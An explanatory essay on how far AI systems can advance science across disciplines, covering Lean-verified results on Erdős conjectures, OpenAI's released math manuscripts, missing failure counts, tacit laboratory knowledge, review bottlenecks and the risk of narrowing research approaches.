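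It is less clear whether Claude reached the result independently. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them. Mestre told CNN he could not show that the company had taken his work. He thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists had guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He was also struck that Claude had used data from the same 2022 experiment as his group, though he accepted that coincidences happen when everyone in a field is doing similar work.

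Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts, so outsiders cannot judge how much it guided the model. A rerun could use a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his drafts. If that model found the same system from the same five examples, the drafts could not explain the result.

The case provides little evidence about work across disciplines, because the search took place within one field. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that AI is good at finding a needle in a haystack, and noted that four of the report's six authors were senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre, of King's College London, was more impressed, because Claude had to judge for itself which patterns were interesting.

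The dispute may also make pooling harder. Mestre says he is ending his projects with Claude, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to enter unpublished results into such tools. If they stop, AI systems will have less access to what specialists know but haven't published.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics has produced stronger evidence of new results, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language that mathematicians use to write exact proofs. If the computer accepts a proof, readers don't have to trust the system that wrote it.

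Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom used Lean to test AI systems on 68 conjectures from Erdős's list and related work, all open in August 2026. Bloom picked the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting, and included only those whose solution by a human would deserve publication in a high-level journal.

Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The checking program rejected any submission that changed the conjecture or assumed the answer.

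A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the attempt cost $405.

They then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. In all, it resolved five of the conjectures:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts |
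|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Colouring networks | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 |

#### Whether the proofs join distant areas

Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, asks how small the largest member N can be in a set of n whole numbers if every choice of numbers from the set has a different total. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} meet this condition, but the largest member of the second is only 7. Doubling from 1 gives N = 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of 2ⁿ, and the best earlier method reduced this to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that N could not fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction,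 however small, there are sets with N below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

The proof translates this question about whole numbers into linear algebra, the study of tables of numbers called matrices. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom found it more natural to think about lattices, which are regular grids of points. Moving a problem from one area to another is a kind of combination of the two, but these areas were not very far apart, because linear algebra is a standard tool throughout mathematics.

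Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, had been open since 1962. It concerns networks of points joined by lines. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture says that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree of k points, as long as n is at least k. With ten points and k = 4, for example, 11 lines guarantee both a chain of four points and one point joined to three others.

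Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways:

1. Put the n points in every possible order and count the lines attached to whichever point comes first.
2. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! of the orders, and each of the m lines has two ends, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!.
3. If the network does not contain a certain tree of k points, an argument by mathematical induction shows that the total is at most (k − 2)n!.
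4. Therefore 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which simplifies to m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

A network with more lines than this must therefore contain the tree. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It solved a well-known problem using existing counting methods, without drawing on a distant field.

The proofs for problems 74 and 126 are also elementary, meaning they use no advanced theory. Problem 571 has the hardest proof of the five, and Adamczewski and Bloom say it will take time to work out how the proof relates to the substantial earlier work on the subject. So at least four of the five look more like clever new arguments within an area than connections between distant areas.

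Access to the literature may also have mattered little. The agent could search 476,000 mathematics papers during each attempt, but in an earlier benchmark by Adamczewski, such access made no difference to accuracy. The models may already have learned most of the useful material in training, or those conjectures may not have depended on overlooked papers.

The test measures how well a system solves problems that somebody else has chosen. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. Swanson's achievement was closer to discovering the right statement, because nobody had given him the question.

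### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

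The claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately, and progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to prime numbers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) lists algebra, number theory, theoretical computer science, logic and topology among the fields covered. One paper is about spin glasses, a type of magnetic material that physicists study.

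Few human mathematicians could work at this level in so many areas, so the collection is good evidence that the model pooled expertise. To find out whether it also combined ideas from different areas, mathematicians would need to trace which earlier results each proof uses and where they came from. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families.

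#### What anyone has verified

Lean has checked many of the proofs, but not all of them. OpenAI says that some of the others could contain errors and that it will publish corrections. Even a proof that passes the check needs human review, as SiliconANGLE noted about ten earlier results that OpenAI announced in August. A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and Lean doesn't show whether the result is important or new.

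News reports differ on whether the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, confirmed OpenAI's math results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group did. International Business Times reports that the group said the collection of results includes solutions to hundreds of open questions but did not endorse the findings. The second account is easier to believe, since checking so many papers would take months or years.

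The group had also urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing and said how many problems it had tried, but Engadget reports that it withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. OpenAI said a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly every paper. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks people should treat that as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

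Two known exceptions to the usual procedure are the work on the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. A person also edited the Riemann paper to make it easier to read.

The 68 conjectures provide a partial outside check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks them, listed 17 as solved by 29 October 2026 and says that OpenAI's release solved many of them at once. Bloom had selected the problems before the release, so OpenAI could not have picked easy ones. In about two months, AI systems went from solving none of them to solving a substantial share.

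### Why the failures matter

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announce their successes and not their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call this "a numerator without a denominator". Ten solved problems would be remarkable if a system had tried 12, and less so if it had tried 10,000. Tao added that companies often don't say what the attempts cost, how much people helped or how much of an answer already existed in the literature.

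The results that OpenAI announced in August are a selection, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026) notes that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result, but did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

Several tests do count failures:

| Test | Attempted | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
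| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each (Adamczewski and Bloom) | 68 conjectures | 2 |
| Four other models, one attempt each (Adamczewski and Bloom) | 68 conjectures each | 0 |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues' proof-search agent | 353 statements of Erdős problems | 9 |
| First Proof, second round, four AI systems | 10 problems | 7 solved by at least one system |

The 353 statements were all those that volunteers had translated into Lean, including variants and parts of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four original problems that Tsoukalas and colleagues' system had unambiguously resolved. First Proof used problems that mathematicians had recently solved in their own research but had not published. Thirty expert referees marked the answers for novelty as well as correctness, without knowing who wrote them. First Proof's problems all had short proofs, which is probably a large part of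 why the success rate was much higher.

Counting failures also gives a better estimate of cost. At $300 an attempt, 68 attempts cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 for each of Astra's two solutions. Astra's further attempts show that spending more helps with some problems and not others. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five conjectures it resolved, but failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others. Finding the five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 each.

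The success rate in OpenAI's October release is harder to calculate. Dividing 372 families by roughly 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but a family may cover more than one problem or include a result that nobody asked for. OpenAI also left out results it considered less significant, and some of the published proofs may be wrong.

#### Missing denominators in biology

Selective reporting does more damage in biology than in mathematics. A valid proof remains valid even if the system failed on a thousand other problems, but an experiment can succeed by chance. If a laboratory tests 100 useless drugs that each have a 5% chance of appearing to work, about five will. A report that described only those five would be misleading even if every measurement was accurate. Readers therefore need to know how many candidates a system proposed, how many the researchers tested and how they chose which ones to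 test.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports its results more completely, including failures, though it is a company's account of its own product. Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 target molecules, with little human help after the first prompt. More than 20% of the designs from each of two Claude models worked, but the success rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. However, the task was to design molecules, not to find a connection between fields.

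A public challenge can also make selective reporting harder, because outsiders know about the problem in advance. Matt von Hippel, a former particle physicist, challenged AI companies to carry out an extremely long calculation in his old subfield. Von Hippel (2026) reports in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* that Claude succeeded within a month. He chose a calculation because its difficulty was easier to judge beforehand than that of having a new idea. Claude's success is therefore impressive evidence of technical skill, but the task didn't require it to notice anything that physicists had missed.

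Claims about collaboration between people and AI are harder to assess. In October 2026, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Muse Spark had helped mathematicians write six papers solving five open problems. The mathematicians used an ordinary chat window, so others could try something similar. But readers can't tell from the number of solved problems which important ideas came from the AI.

None of these tests measures how often an AI system finds a worthwhile link between disciplines. As with Swanson's chains, researchers would have to test a random sample of the system's suggestions and record how many were already published, wrong, or true but useless. They could then give specialists the same task and compare the results.

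## Unwritten skill, experiments, checking and diversity of approach

An AI system that reads faster takes in more of what people have written down, but it doesn't gain skills that nobody has described or measurements that nobody has made. Somebody still has to check its conclusions. If researchers everywhere rely on the same few systems, they may try fewer approaches than they do now.

### Unwritten skill

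*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a classic study of unwritten skill, traced how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, which uses carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, electricity tends to jump through the gas in a single arc, but the laser needs an even discharge. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem with very short pulses of electricity that crossed the gas at right angles to the beam. The laboratory had a working laser in 1968 and announced it in 1970.

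In the summer of 1971 Harry Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser. He interviewed their members, and later those of the North American laboratories that had helped them. Several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded. The laboratories with working lasers had learned through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between laboratories. The equipment was fairly small and cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

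In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later described a detail that people working from articles missed. A wire connected the laser's top electrode to a large, heavy capacitor, which stored electric charge. Someone following a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. A longer wire has more inductance, which slows sudden changes in current, so the laser didn't work. People who had visited a successful laboratory knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

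One sentence about the frame would have been enough, so this knowledge could have been written down but wasn't. The laboratories with working lasers often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise, and could not make them. Collins estimates that it lost about six months and £2,000 as a result. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had a working laser with electrodes made from aluminium banister rail.

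Scientists also withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article proves its authors have done something, but that there is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some British scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more, because they saw other laboratories as competitors. An AI system that had read every article on the laser would have been no better off than the physicists who failed.

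Collins does not claim that nobody could build the laser from published sources. The first articles mainly established who had built it first, but a later one was far more detailed, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. Even so, an American laboratory that decided to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the measurements.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a much longer struggle to repeat 20-year-old Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. The Russians hung the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, and their exact method was too subtle to describe. Western physicists succeeded only after scientists from Glasgow and Moscow had visited each other's laboratories. Collins suggests that a small addition to experimental reports could help others repeat such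 work.

In his study of the laser, Collins also argues that all knowledge depends partly on rules that may be impossible to write down. Someone learning algebra has to know that x means the same thing in chalk as in print, but may stand for something else in the next equation. He compares learning such rules to learning a language, which language models now do well. They follow rules of usage that nobody has fully written down, because they have learned from a vast number of examples.

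A machine may therefore be able to learn a skill that experts can't explain, as long as a record shows them using it. A photograph would have shown where the capacitor stood. However, Collins thought that etiquette probably allowed visitors to remember what they saw but not to photograph it.

#### Beginners in a laboratory

A randomised trial has since tested whether language models can help beginners with practical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves a set of biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Four of those 77 completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%).

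So few people finished that the size of any effect is very uncertain. The result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range (0.74 to 2.62) included no benefit.

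Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. That fits what Collins found, but videos are recordings, so an AI system could in principle learn from millions of them. The trial tested how well mid-2025 models advised beginners, so it doesn't show what newer models, or models that control their own instruments, could do.

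#### Turning local knowledge into data

Hayek thought that much useful knowledge could never reach a central planner. In reply, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI is making more of this knowledge transferable. Computers can read old paper records and learn unstated skills from recordings of experts at work, including transcripts of their speech and data on where they look. They can also find patterns nobody knew about, for example in cases of fraud.

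Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a mathematical model to work out who should control a business with two shops, each run by a local manager. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the business does better when they control their own shops. If head office can acquire the knowledge too, central control is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

λ is the factor by which effort becomes more valuable when head office runs the shops together, and α is the fraction of the value of a manager's effort that she could get without head office. If α is 0.2, running the shops together has to make effort at least 1.6 times as valuable. Below that level, either arrangement might be better.

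Head office may also be unable to keep track of every shop. For N similar shops, of which it can follow only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

With ten shops and the same α, λ has to exceed about 2.5 for central control to do better if head office can follow five of them, but only about 1.2 if it can follow all ten. AI that processes more information therefore favours central control, even if it gets nothing new from the managers.

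The model describes what would happen if local knowledge became transferable, but we can't use it to predict how much of that knowledge AI will capture. One of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples is Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and which varieties to emphasise. The software relied on forecasts of customer numbers, which are easy to record. To capture a baker's feel for dough, engineers would need instruments that measured the dough while she worked, and many examples of good and bad batches.

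Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still have advantages in physical skill, reading other people's expressions and handling rare situations that have left few records, but they expect these advantages to shrink. Work across disciplines often involves rare situations, because few people have tried any particular combination of fields.

They also warn that centralisation could weaken people's incentive to acquire skills. Someone who spends years learning a technique may not want a machine to record it, just as the laser builders did not want to help their competitors.

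Still, if a machine acquired such a skill, copying would spread it much faster than visits do. One inventor of the TEA laser told Collins that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that invitations to speak had halted his development work for a year. Copies of an AI system with his knowledge could have advised every laboratory at once.

### Experiments

Some questions need new observations, which can be surprising, as in the double-slit experiment. But existing measurements may also contain connections between fields that no paper mentions, and the model Ho wants to train on them might find some. She points to work in astronomy that covers more than 200 million objects and 39 kinds of observation and lets astronomers sharpen blurred images.

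Ho gives the example of Newton's laws, whose equations describe both a falling apple and an orbiting planet, even though the two produce very different data. She says that designing a system that could work out such equations for itself from such different measurements remains an open challenge.

Scientific data are also harder to collect in one place than text, because each instrument or simulation has its own format. A reading of 20 means different temperatures on Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers. Ho proposes converting a few basic types of data, such as images and readings over time, into tokens, and adding tokens that describe the instrument. Merging existing models won't work yet, because their designs differ too much. There is also no standard measure of how much knowledge of one field improves a model's work in another.

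#### Choosing experiments well

A machine that can't avoid experiments may still need fewer of them. Ho suggests predicting which new data would improve a model most, and the example of the ring hidden in one of eight boxes shows why the choice matters. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely explanations. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 experiments on average, but ten would be enough if each ruled out half the remaining explanations.

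Real experiments are noisy and rarely divide the possibilities so neatly. Even so, researchers could use a model that predicts results well, as some did on BrainBench, to identify experiments that are likely to confirm what they already know. They could then spend their time on the others.

#### What automation can speed up

Robots that work through the night still have to wait for cells to grow. Suppose one round of an experiment takes ten days, nine of them spent waiting for cells to grow. A robot that did everything else instantly would save one day per round. It could also run hundreds of versions side by side, which helps if researchers know in advance what to try. But if each round depends on the results of the one before, ten rounds would still take 90 days.

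When people know the rules of a system, they can simulate it instead of waiting for real-world results, which is why AlphaGo could learn from so many games. Biologists don't know all the rules of a cell. A simulated cell may help them choose an experiment, but they can't use it to discover a process they have left out of the simulation.

Automation may help with unwritten skill. A robot that followed the published circuit diagram for the TEA laser would have built one that didn't work. But if it could measure the current and try different lengths of wire, it might have found the fault without visiting anyone. A physicist who suspected the wire could have done the same.

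### Checking

AI systems can produce work faster than people can check it, and the evidence is clearest in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting. The study covers 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

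The average for active developers rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number grew 3.1 times because there were also more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review. Automated reviewers took on a growing part of the work:

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
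| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Out of every 100 pull requests at the start, people commented on about 39 and left 61 without comment. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, or 310, they would comment on about 65 and leave 245 without comment, roughly four times the earlier number.

The quality of the code did not visibly fall. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not seem to lead to extra bug fixes over the next two weeks. Perhaps many of the lost human reviews had been catching few problems. But He and colleagues point out that their measures would miss many defects, as well as code that becomes hard to maintain, so they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The study also covered only one company, which did not limit its spending on AI tools, and other companies may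 have different results.

Human review still became a bottleneck. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to acceptance.

Checking is likely to be harder in science than in software. A software company can often reverse a bad change quickly, while a false claim about a drug may go undetected until somebody runs a trial. A paper that joins two fields also needs a referee who knows both, or several who each know one. An engineer and a physician could each approve half of such a paper without noticing that the two halves use "stress" to mean different things.

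#### Letting machines do the checking

Machines can do some of this checking, as Lean does with proofs. A computer can run thousands of tests on a new program in minutes, but the tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. No program can establish from published papers alone that fish oil helps people with Raynaud's disease.

An AI reviewer can read a claim on any subject, but it may make the same mistakes as the AI system that produced the claim. Suppose the first system and the reviewer each miss one error in five. If their mistakes are independent, one error in 25 gets past both. If they are copies of one model and always miss the same errors, one in five still gets past both, because the reviewer catches nothing that the first system missed.

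A company could reduce the problem by using an AI reviewer from another developer, trained on different data. Models trained on much of the same literature may still share its errors, though.

### Diversity of approach

Groups can also miss good answers when their members share everything at once. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups working on a complicated problem. Each member either copied a more successful contact or tried a small change to its own solution. Groups whose members could all see each other's solutions improved fastest at first, but less connected groups did better in the long run.

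Imagine ten people with radios, looking for the highest point in a foggy landscape. One soon finds a 300-metre hill. If all the others hear and join her, nobody will find the 900-metre mountain in the next valley. If only two hear, the rest keep looking. Sharing everything would be better if there were only one hill, because they would all reach the top sooner.

In 2016 Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found a similar effect in groups of people. Participants combined ingredients to make increasingly good products, and the best ones required discoveries from two separate lines of development. Fully connected groups tended to settle early on one line. Partly connected groups were more likely to keep both lines going, so they had more to combine later. Settling early is a particular concern for work across disciplines, which depends on somebody having developed each field separately.

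AI systems that constantly averaged their weights would resemble the fully connected groups. Developers can avoid this by keeping copies apart, giving them different methods or sources, and comparing their results later. That would be easier than keeping human scientists apart, since they hear about one another's successes even when this doesn't help their research.

Ten copies of one model may all try the same approach to a problem, because they have the same tendencies. Training them separately would make their approaches more varied but their weights harder to average, so developers may have to choose between the two. Separately trained copies could still exchange results as text, as scientists do.

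#### Whether AI is narrowing science

We don't yet know whether AI is already reducing the variety of research. The study of 41 million papers by Hao, Evans and colleagues (2026) linked AI use to well-established fields, but it can't show that AI draws scientists towards those fields. Scientists chose whether to use AI, and early adopters may also be drawn to popular topics.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving AI tools to a random selection of scientists and recording what they studied. A more practical option is the method used by He and colleagues, who compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI did not change at that time. Applied to scientists' choice of topics, this method would remove the effect of lasting differences between people. It could still mislead if scientists started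 using AI just as they moved to a new topic.

#### Whether people keep what machines discover

When a machine finds a better approach, people have to recognise and learn it before it can become part of their own knowledge. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested this with 1,155 people. Players made ten moves through a network, and each move won or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach moves worth 400 points each. People rarely discover it because they prefer to avoid losses.

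The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were computer programs. The programs had trained on 1,000 networks in the time it took people to practise on six. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one player and copied that player's moves before playing for themselves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

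Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that player. In the 15 populations that had included machines, people learned the strategy from the machines, and nine of these populations still had it in the last generation. In each generation that learned from others, about 30–50% of the people in these 15 populations also described the strategy in writing, which means many of them understood what they were doing.

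Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can last if people would struggle to find it themselves but can learn it and see that it is better. In their simulation, machines had no lasting benefit when learners copied someone at random instead of choosing the best performer. The game made the best performer easy to identify by giving everyone a score. In science, it may take years to find out which of two approaches is better.

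Some discoveries may also be too hard for people to learn. Brinkmann and colleagues note that biologists have not yet gained new intuitions about proteins from AlphaFold, despite its success. Ho wants to make scientific models easier to learn from by translating their calculations into equations people can read. Nobody has yet done this completely for a full-scale transformer, the type of network behind language models.

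The experiment also shows how quickly variety can disappear. When players could first learn from others, 90% chose to copy a machine. By the last generation, every player in these populations had learned through a chain that began with a machine. This did no harm because the machines had found the best strategy. If they had found one that was better than the human strategies but not the best, people would have had the same reason to copy it, and fewer would have kept looking for a better one.
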